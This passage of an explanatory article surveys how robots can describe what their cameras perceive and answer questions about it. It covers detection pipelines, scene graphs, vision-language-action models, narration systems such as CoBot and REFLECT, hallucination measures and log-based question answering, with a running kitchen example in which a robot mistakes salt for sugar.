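# Robots that describe what they see and answer questions about it: what transparent robot vision requires

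## How a robot's vision produces something it can report

A robot that works among people uses cameras to detect what is around it, and then acts on the result. It may pick up one jar rather than another, or stop because someone has stepped into its path. Each such action depends on a perceptual conclusion, which is anything the robot's vision system treats as true of the scene ("the jar on the left contains sugar", "there is a person ahead"). Bystanders see an arm move or a wheel stop, but have to guess the conclusion behind it. Roboticists have therefore asked for robots that can state their conclusions and answer questions about them. One of these roboticists, Manuela Veloso, has said that such conversations will be essential.

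The demand comes from two research fields. Explainable AI goes back to programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections in the early 1970s and could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. The neural networks that later took over image recognition contain a great many learned numbers instead of such rules, and much of the field now works on recovering reasons from them. Research on service robots, the machines meant to fetch and carry in homes, hospitals and shops, started with the user's questions. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe someone who asks for a cold fizzy drink and watches the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may wonder what the robot is doing, how a drink from the pantry will end up cold, or why the robot is ignoring the refrigerator (a younger brother drank the cold one that morning). People often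 don't know what task a robot is performing. Sakai and Nagai point out that this "what" question hardly arises in explainable AI, because the person using an image classifier already knows its task.

### A jar of salt

In an invented example, a user asks a kitchen robot for the sugar, and the robot hands over a jar of salt. Its detector, the component that finds and labels objects, had scored the jar 0.62 for "sugar" and 0.31 for "salt".

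The user could want four different things from the robot at this point. One is a description, which states what the robot concluded from what it saw without giving the reasons, such as "The jar on the left contains sugar." From this, the user can tell that the robot misread the jar and did not mishear the request.

The user may also want to know how sure the robot was. The score of 0.62 is the detector's confidence, and here the runner-up matters as much as the winner. "Sugar, 0.62" expresses a vague doubt about everything, whereas "sugar 0.62, salt 0.31" names the one mistake worth checking for. (Whether a detector is right 62% of the time when it gives a score of 0.62 is a further matter, which depends on its calibration.)

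An explanation states why a robot reached a conclusion or why it took an action, and people easily confuse the two. For example, a robot might wrongly classify a jar as sugar and hand it to the user. It may have classified the jar as sugar because of the white grains behind the glass, or because its training images showed sugar in jars of that shape. It handed the jar over because the user asked for sugar and this jar had the highest sugar score. The explanation of the handover can be correct without helping the user understand the mistake, since the robot made a sensible choice based on a false conclusion.

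A perceptual question is one about what the robot saw, what it failed to see or how it knew. Some, such as "Did you notice the other jar?", can be answered with a description. Others, such as "How do you know that's sugar?", call for an explanation. Sakai and Nagai set explainable AI aside when they define explanation for robots because, they argue, its methods help experts debug a model but do little for communication with anyone else. The jar of salt suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain. The user isn't debugging a model but still wants to know why the jar looked like sugar, which is a question about image recognition.

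Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out what the robot has perceived, concluded and decided. In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) calls a system transparent when it provides enough information about its internal state for people to accomplish their objectives. On that view, the cook needs a label and perhaps a warning, while an engineer looking for the fault needs the scores and the image. Reciting all of it to the cook could be worse than saying nothing, and Walker calls a robot that overwhelms its human collaborators with status information a hazard. Speech that reveals nothing about the robot itself, such as a weather forecast, does not count as transparency.

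Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model inside the robot gets from its input to its output. A robot can be fairly transparent even if its model is not interpretable. For example, it might display "sugar 0.62, salt 0.31" for a jar when nobody can tell how the model arrived at those figures.

### From the camera image to the planner

Many robots use separate programs for seeing and acting, which pass messages to one another. Engineers call this design modular. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a typical example. A camera captures a colour image and a depth reading for each pixel. A segmentation model then draws a box round each object and produces a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. The system has not yet identified the objects at this stage.

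The name comes from a second model, CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture matches the phrase. The classifier compares the outlined region with "sugar", "salt", "flour" and the other names on its list, and converts the similarities into scores. If the scores sum to one, the jar's 0.62 and 0.31 leave 0.07 for all the other candidates. If "salt" had not been on the list, the robot would have had no salt score to report, and the score for sugar would probably have been higher.

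Position follows from geometry. A point that appears at pixel $(u, v)$ and at depth $z$ lies at

$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f_x}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,z}{f_y}$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a jar that appears 120 pixels left of centre at a depth of 0.8 metres is 0.16 metres to the left of the camera's line of sight.

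The system now works out how the objects relate to one another and stores the objects and relations in a scene graph. Some systems use explicit rules for this. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), one object is "on" another if its centre lies above the other's supporting surface within a set threshold. *ExploreVLM* (2025) instead infers the relations from the picture with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, and presents the resulting graph as interpretable. The graph is readable, but an engineer has no way to check how the model arrived at "on" that compares with checking the geometric rule against the measurements.

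*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) specifies what one robot stores about each object. The software matches each labelled box to a mask by their overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) and discards candidates with an overlap below 0.1. The table shows the remaining record for the jar, with invented values.

| Field in the record | Value for the jar | What the robot could convey from it |
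|---|---|---|
| Label | sugar | "This is sugar." |
| Lasting identity | jar_1 | "It is the jar I moved earlier." |
| Box and mask | pixel coordinates | an outline round the jar on a screen |
| 3D centre and size | 0.16 m left, 0.8 m away, 0.15 m tall | "It is on the left, within reach." |
| Relation | (jar_1, on, shelf_2) | "It is on the second shelf." |

The record has no field for a score. A robot that kept only this record could tell the user what it saw but not how sure it was, because it would not have saved the classifier's scores of 0.62 and 0.31.

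Other systems use scores to decide what to store. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), new sensor data must pass a confidence check before it enters the scene graph, and the threshold is higher for larger clouds of 3D points, which the system treats as riskier. Data that fails leaves no trace in the graph. If the data for a second jar fails, a robot that consults only its graph may tell the user there was no second jar, even though the jar appeared in the camera image and the detector responded to it. The robot could give a better answer if it kept and consulted an execution log, a time-stamped record of sensor data, detections and actions. *Show, Don't Tell* also acknowledges that the graph will not always hold exactly one record per object, so a robot that counted jars from it could miscount.

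The planner is the last stage. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* uses the graph as the state for a planner that works in PDDL, a formal language in which a programmer lists facts and actions, along with the facts that each action requires and changes. In ordinary PDDL, a fact either holds or does not. Once the state includes the fact that jar_1 contains sugar, every later step treats this as certain, even though the jar scored only twice as high for sugar as for salt. The resulting plan to find the sugar, grasp it and hand it over includes no uncertainty about what is in the jar.

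Each action in the plan has a stated condition, so the robot can easily give a fair account of why it acted by reading the plan back. But none of these records explain why the region matched "sugar" more closely than "salt", because that reason lies inside CLIP, which is a neural network like any other.

### When one network does the whole job

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, removes most of the intermediate records. It is one neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot actions, sometimes with text. OpenVLA, an open-source example with seven billion parameters, produces no text. At each step it outputs seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes. If the kitchen robot ran on such a model, its hand would move to the salt, but no file would record the jar or a label or score for it.

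The network may still carry information about the jar in its hidden states, the intermediate values it computes between image and action. OpenVLA has 33 layers of these, each with 4,096 numbers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether relations between objects could be read from those numbers. They ran the model on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and kept five successful runs of each. At every moment they recorded the hidden states and the true state of the scene, such as whether the bowl was on the plate and whether the gripper held it. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, to predict those facts, and tested them on runs not used in training.

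The probes were right more than 90% of the time in most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to show up in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order. They also connected the probes to DIARC, a rule-based control system, which received statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" in symbolic form. DIARC could use these statements to catch contradictions, such as a bowl being both on a plate and inside a drawer. An operator's screen showed each statement in green as it became true, and a slider let the operator go back through the run afterwards.

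So a person can recover something like a description from a network that produces no words, but how much they can recover is less clear. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames but did not balance the rest, so for a relation that holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always output "false" would be right 95% of the time. The ten tasks used the same objects in almost the same places, and using only successful runs left out failures, when a user would most want an answer. A probe also covers only the facts someone trained it on, so without a probe for "contains salt", the kitchen robot would have nothing to report about the salt.

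Explanations also need care because they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect the process that actually produced the action. In one test in *STAGE* (2026), a probe recovered the target object from a model's hidden state in all 180 test pairs, but the model's action was sensitive to the target in only about 9% of them.

### What current robot models put into words

VLAs traditionally turned instructions directly into movement, but Google DeepMind has announced one that writes text before it moves (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). The technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), reproduces some of this text. One passage gives the next step as picking up a yellow tennis ball from the table with the left hand, and describes how the arm will move. In the kitchen, if the text named the sugar jar as the next thing to pick up, an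 attentive user could catch the mistake before the hand closed. The report presents qualitative evidence that such text makes the robot more interpretable. The measured benefit was that the robot got further through multi-step tasks.

Most conversation with the user is handled by a separate model from the one that controls the robot's movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a vision-language model that talks with people, answers questions about images and plans the task, then hands the movement to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The vision-language model's reports about the scene are not always reliable. It was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five bands of task progress, so a robot's statement that it is nearly finished deserves some caution.

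Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, includes a sample output from this model that lists ten labels, such as "small banana" and "light blue bowl", each with a point in the image. This is again an explicit record that a person can read, but it has no confidence scores. For the jar, the model would give the word "sugar" and a location, but nothing equivalent to the 0.31 for salt. Google advises developers to query the model several times and average the results where precision matters. A developer could adapt that advice to labels by counting how often the model answers "salt", but this would take extra time and would measure only how consistent the model is.

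A label may not identify the object. In another example, from Google's *Spatial reasoning*, the model is asked which object to remove to make room for a laptop. It returns a point and a label that repeats the wording of the request. A robot arm can act on the point, but a person who could not see it on a screen would not know what the robot was about to pick up.

The latest release is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026 as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. Only robotics partners have access to it. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a pilot in which a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, states that the system can explain its approach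 while it performs an action and that users can redirect it in everyday language, but it gives no figure for how often the explanations are correct.

Using one network to talk and another to move the robot also means that what the robot says may not match what it does. Each network interprets the camera image separately, so the first might correctly tell the user that the jar on the left contains salt while the second, instructed to pick up the sugar, reaches for that same jar. The older modular systems largely avoided this problem because the planner and any program that composed sentences could use the same record of the jar.

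## Describing a scene in words

Engineers have tried three ways to turn what a robot sees into sentences. A program can fill in sentence templates from a log of detected objects, a language model can write from a text summary of the detections, or a vision-language model can describe the camera image directly, with no record in between. The second and third methods allow freer speech, but they make it harder to trace a word back to what prompted it.

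### Filling in templates

CoBot, a mobile robot that escorted visitors and carried objects through office buildings at Carnegie Mellon University, could narrate its trips. Selvaraj (2017) calls this verbalization, by analogy with visualization, in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a thesis that Veloso co-supervised. A researcher debugging the robot and a visitor walking beside it want different accounts of the same trip, so the program takes three settings. Abstraction sets the vocabulary. Level 1 uses raw map coordinates, level 2 uses distances, times and angles, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses landmarks such as kitchens and numbered offices. Locality sets whether the account covers the whole trip, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one landmark. Specificity sets the amount of detail, from one overall statement, to a statement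 for each floor, to an account of every stretch of the route.

One of Selvaraj's examples is a trip from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh. Suppose a researcher wants landmarks, the whole route and full detail. The program picks the landmark vocabulary and labels each point on the route with the room, corridor or bridge it lies in. It keeps all the points, because the researcher asked for the whole route, and merges neighbours that share a label, which leaves seven stretches. For each stretch, it fills in a template such as "I went through the [corridor]", choosing the verb at random from a few synonyms to avoid repetition. Finally, it joins the sentences with "then". The route described goes through the 3200 corridor, up in the elevator, over a bridge, past the kitchen and along the 7400 corridor to the office door.

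A person accompanying the robot might want to know only how far they walked on the seventh floor. If abstraction is set to level 2, locality to that floor and specificity to its lowest level, the program adds distances and times to the route, discards the part on the third floor and merges the rest into one stretch. CoBot then says, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

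Selvaraj ran all 36 combinations of settings on 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overall statements averaged 10 to 18. The settings do change the account, but the test counted words and involved no listeners, so it did not show whether people would choose sensible settings or understand what they heard.

The narration also depends less on vision than it may seem. CoBot says it passed the kitchen because its estimated position matched a point that someone had labelled "kitchen" on the map. If the kitchen became an office, CoBot would keep reporting a kitchen until someone changed the label. Selvaraj considered hand labelling impractical for large buildings, and trained a classifier to recognise one kind of label, the floor, from a camera image.

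### Summarising detections for a language model

Templates cover only what their programmer foresaw. A language model can combine facts in ways that no template covers, but a text-only model first needs the scene described in text. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), an early and influential example of this approach from Columbia University, produces a three-layer summary of what happened during a failed task so that a language model can work out what went wrong.

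The bottom layer covers every moment of the recording. It turns detections into a scene graph, much as the modular systems described earlier do, and uses fixed rules to identify eight spatial relations. For instance, one object counts as inside another if they are within 5 centimetres of each other and more than half of the first object's 3D points lie within the second's outline. CLIP chooses each object's state, such as "turned on", from a list, and a similar model for sound labels noises such as running water. The middle layer keeps only the moments when the graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. Each moment becomes a few lines of text with a time, an action and a list of what the robot saw and heard. The top layer contains only the observations at the end of each step.

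The language model, GPT-4, starts with the top layer. In one example, the robot has to boil water. GPT-4 checks each step and finds that the last one, putting the pot on the fourth burner, has failed because the gripper is empty. The system then gives GPT-4 the middle layer up to that point. The entry for 00:36 includes an empty gripper and the sound "something drops", and GPT-4 concludes that the robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

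Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, and human judges decided whether each explanation was correct and informative. For failures in carrying out a plan, rather than in the plan itself, the judges accepted 88.4% of the explanations in simulation and 68.8% in the real world. The simulated figure is higher than it would be with imperfect object detection, because the simulator identified every object correctly. The real-world figure is based on so few cases that a single one changes it by about six points.

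When Liu and colleagues replaced their structured summaries with captions from BLIP2, a general image-captioning model, the real-world figure fell from 68.8% to 6.25%. For one image BLIP2 produced "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", which is true but almost useless. The structured summary of the same image recorded that the fridge door was open, an apple was in the white bowl and the dark blue bowl was in the gripper. The figure was also low, at 37.5%, when a language model condensed the bottom layer. One of its summaries mentioned that the robot had failed to pick up an egg but left out the cause, a closed fridge.

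Later systems use the same basic design. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which narrates a robot's experience from selected key events, and uses REFLECT as a baseline for explaining failures. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to a four-legged guide robot for blind people. Every few seconds, the software lists the type, distance and direction of each detected object, along with the next points on the planned path, and asks a language model for a comment of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

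Twelve people walked a corridor with the robot. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the rest were sighted but wore eye masks. They rated their satisfaction with the robot's comments at 3.74 out of 5 when it described both obstacles and the path, and at 3.30 when it described only obstacles, though with so few people that difference could be chance. The score fell to 3.26 when the robot commented more often.

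### Speaking straight from the image

A vision-language model doesn't need a scene graph or a list of detections to describe a scene. In *The World According to a Social Robot*, Sievers (2026) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to Pixtral 12B, a model from the French company Mistral. Pepper's forehead camera took a picture every four seconds. Whenever a person spoke, the software sent the model the latest picture and the conversation so far, and Pepper spoke the model's reply. Using the image added about 0.4 seconds to the average response time, bringing it to 1.7 seconds. Sievers tried the robot in five settings.

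| Setting | What Pepper got right | What Pepper missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, person at a table | A large bookshelf; the person drinking from a cup | Sievers mentions no error |
| Terrace | Fine weather, a green garden and, when asked about objects, a bench at the far end | Sievers mentions no error |
| Living room, person on a couch | The couch and the writing on the person's T-shirt | Sievers mentions no error |
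| Kitchen, person at the stove | The kitchen, and a cooking pot once it was in view | Whatever was on the stove, which the camera could not see from its angle |
| Person working at a computer | Someone working at a computer with a monitor | Sometimes took the laptop for a tablet |

This list is encouraging, but it comes from an informal trial with no count of errors. The instructions also told the model to use the image for conversation instead of describing it, so the trial shows what Pepper happened to mention but gives little evidence of how complete or accurate a requested description would be. Pepper failed in the kitchen because it keeps its gaze on the person it is talking to and hardly registered anything outside that view.

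Pepper's model generates only text. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025), Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues at the University of Manchester trained one network to generate both text and arm movements, hoping to build transparency into the robot's learning from the start. Given a camera image and a goal, such as arranging coloured blocks in a line, the network produces a short sentence about its next step, then symbols that encode an arm movement. The team first trained it on about 95,000 questions about robot tasks, then on recordings of an arm pushing blocks around a board, in which people had captioned each step.

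On recordings held out for testing, models that produced the sentence often predicted movements more accurately. After the training on questions, the average cosine similarity between predicted and recorded movements was 0.16 for the model that produced the sentence and 0.01 for the one that did not. A similarity of 1 means two movements point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, so even the better model's predictions were usually far from the recorded direction. Without that earlier training, and with the same coding of movements, producing the sentence did not bring this improvement.

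The network's sentences are more like announcements than descriptions. From "Move green circle towards center", a listener learns that the robot has found a green circle, but nothing about the rest of the board. Wulff and colleagues also caution that nothing guarantees that the movement will match the sentence, so using a single network does not by itself prevent a robot from saying one thing and doing another.

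### What a good description has to do

A description should be true of the scene. If a robot mistakes salt for sugar and says "The jar on the left contains sugar," it reports its conclusion accurately, but the description is false. Choosing different words cannot correct the conclusion, but the robot could make a weaker statement that is true, such as "There is a jar of white grains on the left."

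The words also need grounding, a link to the part of the scene or sensor data they refer to. In the kitchen, "the jar on the left" should link to one outlined region of the image. A vision-language model might produce "There is sugar on the shelf" mainly because kitchen shelves usually hold sugar. If a jar at the back happens to contain some, the sentence is true by luck, but it does not help the user check the jar in the robot's hand. Even a well-grounded phrase can mislead if the listener cannot tell which object it refers to. When a user faces the robot, the jar on the robot's left is on the user's right, so pointing at it or outlining it on a screen would be safer than saying "left".

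The robot must also choose what to mention. Somebody waiting for sugar does not need a list of everything on the shelf, but should probably hear about a second jar of white grains, because that is the most likely source of a mix-up. The choice also depends on the listener. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an arm that fails to grasp an object. An expert should hear that the software found "no valid inverse kinematics solution" (no set of joint angles that would put the hand in the right place), while a bystander should hear "I could not reach the object."

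Users differ in more than expertise. In the trial by Young and colleagues, one blind participant found exact distances hard to picture while walking and preferred words such as "near", whereas two of the blindfolded sighted participants wanted numbers. The blind participants also liked to hear what kind of object was ahead, and did not report the overload that sighted participants felt when the comments came more often. CoBot's settings could accommodate such differences if someone sets them correctly for each user. A language model can try to select the relevant details by itself, but the results are mixed. Pepper's model sometimes described the whole scene when asked about one detail.

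A description should also separate what the robot saw from what it inferred. The camera registers white grains behind glass, and "sugar" is an inference from their appearance. A printed label reading "sugar" would be better evidence, but the contents would still be an inference. "I see a jar of white grains, and I think it's sugar" makes the distinction clear and invites the user to check. Pepper mixed the two in the first living room when it took the person with the cup to be having a break from reading, a reasonable guess from a bookshelf and a drink. GPT-4 did the same with the pot, since the text it received mentioned only a noise and an empty gripper.

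Robots also combine what they see with information from other sources. *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026) describes a museum robot whose vision-language model receives three camera images along with stored descriptions of every exhibit within 20 metres. The stored text probably makes the robot's descriptions richer, but a visitor cannot tell whether the robot has seen an exhibit or is relying only on the stored text. The exhibit might be behind a wall or away for repair.

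Observations are easiest to distinguish from inferences and stored knowledge when the robot uses templates, because the programmer knows where each word comes from and can write "I see" before a detection and "according to my map" before a landmark. A vision-language model produces an observation such as "white" and an inference such as "sugar" by the same process. Engineers can instruct it to mark its inferences, but it would generate those marks by that process too, so they could also be wrong.

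Listeners may not welcome the extra words. Both blind participants in the guide-robot trial said the robot's definite tone made them trust it, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". But the language model's input text contained no confidence scores, so the tone did not indicate how reliable the detections were. The robot also announced some turns that did not exist.

### Objects that are not there

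Vision-language models sometimes name objects that are absent from the scene, an error known as hallucination. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses two common ways to measure it. POPE asks a model yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a kettle in this image?" and checks the answers. CHAIR examines free descriptions, and in one version calculates

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{number of absent objects named}}{\text{number of objects named}}$$

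If a robot says that it sees a jar, a spoon and a kettle, and there is no kettle, the result is one third. The other version, CHAIR$_S$, is the share of descriptions with at least one such object. Calling the salt "sugar" would also count if there is no sugar in view. But a wrong name for a real object affects a user differently from an invented object, because the first leads the user to the wrong jar and the second makes them search for something that isn't there.

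Measurements on robots' own images often combine hallucination with other errors. Schuler, Dewald and colleagues (2025), in *From the Laboratory to Real-World Application*, ran SmolVLM2, a model small enough for a robot's onboard computer, on 2,817 five-second clips that their mobile platforms had recorded in the German city of Trier. Human judges found 65.4% of the descriptions fully correct, with 79.6% correct in city streets and 53.3% inside campus buildings, where people were doing more varied things. The model described the relevant objects correctly in 83.2% of clips. The other 16.8% includes clips in which it left out or miscounted objects, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. Some errors were inventions, however. When a whiteboard was in view, the model tended to include it in the action, and it described a person climbing a ladder as also "writing on a whiteboard".

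Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) studied misnaming in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* A camera on a robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects, most of them tools and fasteners. Software cut each object out of the image, and eight openly available models described it. The best model's score for agreement with human captions fell from 1.43 on the real tools to 0.60 on the plastic objects. One model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another called a plastic bolt a firearm. Both captions referred to a single cut-out object, so a description can be well grounded and still badly wrong. An automatic score that uses a language model to grade captions gave the firearm caption one of its mildest penalties, apparently because the sentence was fluent and detailed. With ten objects in each set, the study is better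 evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

What people say to a robot can also cause hallucinations. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve language models a household task and a text list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked them to state the goals the robot should achieve. When the task matched the scene, 1.5% of the objects that Llama 3.3 70B named were absent from the scene. When the researchers paired the task with an unrelated scene, such as a task that called for a washing machine in a home without one, the figure rose to 37.6%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose only from 0% to 6%.

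These models read lists instead of looking at images, and a small follow-up test suggested that having both reduces the problem. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Still, the result suggests that neutral captioning tests could underestimate hallucination in conversation, where people constantly name things, sometimes wrongly, as when a user asks for the sugar in a kitchen that has only salt.

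A robot can reach a hallucination rate of zero by saying nothing, so the rate should be read with a measure of what the robot leaves out. For driving, *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) defines a critical omission rate, the share of scenes in which the model fails to mention at least one safety-critical object, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign. It notes that such an omission can be worse than naming an irrelevant object that isn't there. The guide robot's detector did not detect walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. If the robot says "path clear" in front of a beam, CHAIR would record no error, because the robot has not named an absent object.

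## Answering questions about what was seen

A description contains only what the robot's software selects, so a person who wants to know something else has to ask. Answering is harder than describing in one respect, because the person chooses the subject and may ask about something the robot never recorded.

### What people want to know

To find out which questions a household robot should expect, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people online (*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, 2025). They prepared 22 scenarios, mostly short videos of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or filling a dishwasher. The rest were written, such as a list of what a robot had done while its owner was at work. Participants wrote what they would want to ask the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer. Wachowiak then sorted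 the questions into 12 categories.

The largest category of questions, at 21.4%, covers details of what the robot did, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. (The paper's abstract gives 22.5%, but the shares here come from its chart, which covers all 12 categories.) Most of the perceptual questions fall into three smaller categories.

| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
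| State of the environment | 8.1% | "Did the dishes look rinsed when you put them in the dishwasher?" |
| How did you know | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Together these make up about one question in six, but this is a rough count of perceptual questions. The technical category includes questions about batteries, for instance, and "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" is categorized under the robot's assessment of its own work, though the answer depends on what the robot saw.

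Participants gave the highest ratings, 4.01 on average, to questions about potential issues, such as what happens if the robot drops something or how it catches its own mistakes. Why-questions, the focus of most research on explainable robots, came second to last at 3.58. "How did you know" questions averaged about 3.95, calculated from the reported differences between categories. So people seem to care more about where a robot's knowledge comes from than about why it acted. However, the top and bottom categories were only 0.48 points apart, and participants typically differed by more than that in how highly they rated questions in general.

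An earlier study by Wachowiak's group, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), seems to suggest the opposite. The study's 186 participants watched 16 videos and indicated whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), cover seven types of situation, including successes, errors, uncertainty and breaches of social norms. An explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

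The two results are compatible if people mainly want reasons when something has gone wrong. The videos in the 2025 study came from public robot demonstrations, in which little probably went wrong. The 2024 study also compared explanations with responses such as an apology or a request for help, rather than comparing kinds of questions. Someone who has just received salt instead of sugar, the kind of situation the 2024 study covers, would probably want to know why.

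In the 2025 study, questions about the state of the environment made up 9.8% of those asked by people who had little experience with robots, compared with 3.1% for more experienced people. The experienced group had only 24 people, but the difference suggests that the most basic questions about what a robot perceives come from the people least able to look up the answer in a log.

The wording of a question often does not show what kind of answer it needs. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) lists typical questions for a kitchen robot and the problem behind each. "Why didn't you give me the lemon?" is about a lemon the robot had not seen, "Why didn't you pick the jello box?" is about a box out of its reach, and "Why didn't you pick the peeler?" is about an object that nobody had set the robot up to handle. A user could ask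 any of these questions about any of the three objects, so the robot has to check its own records to give the right answer.

### Searching the log

CoBot, the office robot that narrated its trips, answered questions by searching its execution log. The log contained every message that the robot's programs exchanged, on more than 50 channels at 60 messages a second. Engineers normally use such logs to find faults, but Perera and Veloso (2018) used them as the robot's memory in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*.

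One example is the question "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" A parser first labels "how long" as a quantity, "usually" as an operation, "escort" as a task and "the lab" as a destination. CoBot then translates each phrase into a term that its search software can use, so "usually" becomes AVG, for average, and "the lab" becomes room F3201. Finally, it selects the records of escort tasks to F3201 and averages their durations. Other operations find the largest or smallest value, add values up, count or list the matching records, or check whether any exist.

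The translations come from a table that grows with use. For each phrase $e$ and possible meaning $\gamma$, the table holds a count $C_{\gamma,e}$ of how often the phrase has had that meaning. The probability of a particular meaning $\gamma^*$ is its share of the total:

$$p(\gamma^*) = \frac{C_{\gamma^*,e}}{\sum_{\gamma} C_{\gamma,e}}$$

If "farthest" had referred to the largest value nine times and to the sum once, CoBot would choose the largest value, with a probability of 0.9. When a phrase is not in the table, CoBot asks the user what it means and stores the reply.

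Twenty people wrote 140 questions about time and distance for the test, and Perera and Veloso could use 133 of them. The parser's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was 0.84 out of 1. The translation table started empty, so at first CoBot had to ask about everything. By the end it was translating about five questions in seven correctly without asking. It still needed help because people kept using expressions that were new to it. The test evaluated CoBot's understanding of the questions but not its answers.

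Perera and Veloso also considered what makes a good answer. If someone asks how long CoBot's shortest task took, "42 seconds" is correct, but the person can't verify it. To make the answer what Perera and Veloso call checkable, CoBot adds that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. For totals and averages, it gives the number of tasks and the longest and shortest times. These details let a reader catch an apparently accidental error in one printed example, where CoBot reports 14 escort tasks, a total of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds, although 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.50.

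None of these questions is about what CoBot saw, but its log includes how many people and open doors it detected, so the same operations could probably answer "Did you see anyone in the corridor?" Even if the log contains a matching record, the detector may have been wrong, so the robot would also need to show the camera image for someone to check the answer.

Searching by label can also give wrong answers. Suppose the kitchen robot picks up some salt but mislabels it, and its log contains only the winning label for each object. If the user then asks whether it saw any salt, the search finds no record and the robot says it saw none.

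### Tracing a belief to its source

A search can retrieve a conclusion without showing what supports it. *Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021) describes a robot that can also trace its beliefs, meaning all the statements that its logic program treats as true. The robot rearranges blocks, mugs and toys on a table. Some of its beliefs come directly from images, and others follow from rules, such as the rule that any object with a small base is unstable.

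Suppose someone asks why the robot believes that a certain block is unstable. The program looks for rules that lead to this conclusion and finds the rule that an object with a small base is unstable. It checks the robot's beliefs and finds that the block has a small base. The program then looks for an explanation of that belief, and finds the rule that an object has a small base if it is big and the object below it is small. Both facts are among the robot's beliefs. The program repeats these steps until no rule supports the facts that remain, then puts those facts into a sentence template. The robot answers that the block is big and is standing on a small one.

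A trace can end in an action or an observation. *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021) gives examples of both. When asked why it believed that a white cube was on a green cylinder, the robot answered that it had put it there at step 4. When asked why it believed that a red cube was below a blue one, it replied, "Because I observed the red cube below the blue cube in step zero." The user learns from this second answer that the belief came from the camera and not from a rule or an earlier action. But the trace stops there, so the robot cannot say what in the image led to "below".

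Mota and colleagues tested the tracing on a two-armed Baxter robot. They laid out 40 arrangements of five to seven objects, gave the robot five goals for each and asked four questions per goal, or 800 in all. For questions about beliefs, 99% of the facts in the robot's answers belonged there, and the answers included 100% of the expected facts. For questions about why it had taken an action, both figures were about 95%. Without the rules the robot had learned from experience, the figures for actions dropped to 76% and 67%, while those for beliefs barely changed.

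These are high scores, but a correct trace can start from a false observation. Mota and colleagues estimate that the robot misrecognised spatial relations about 15% of the time. The logic also treats everything it contains as certain. On the Baxter, an observation becomes a fact only if its probability is high, for example at least 0.9, so "sugar" at 0.62 would not qualify. In *Answer me this*, the most likely label becomes a fact whatever its probability, so that robot would explain that it had observed sugar in the jar without expressing any doubt.

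### Asking which object the person means

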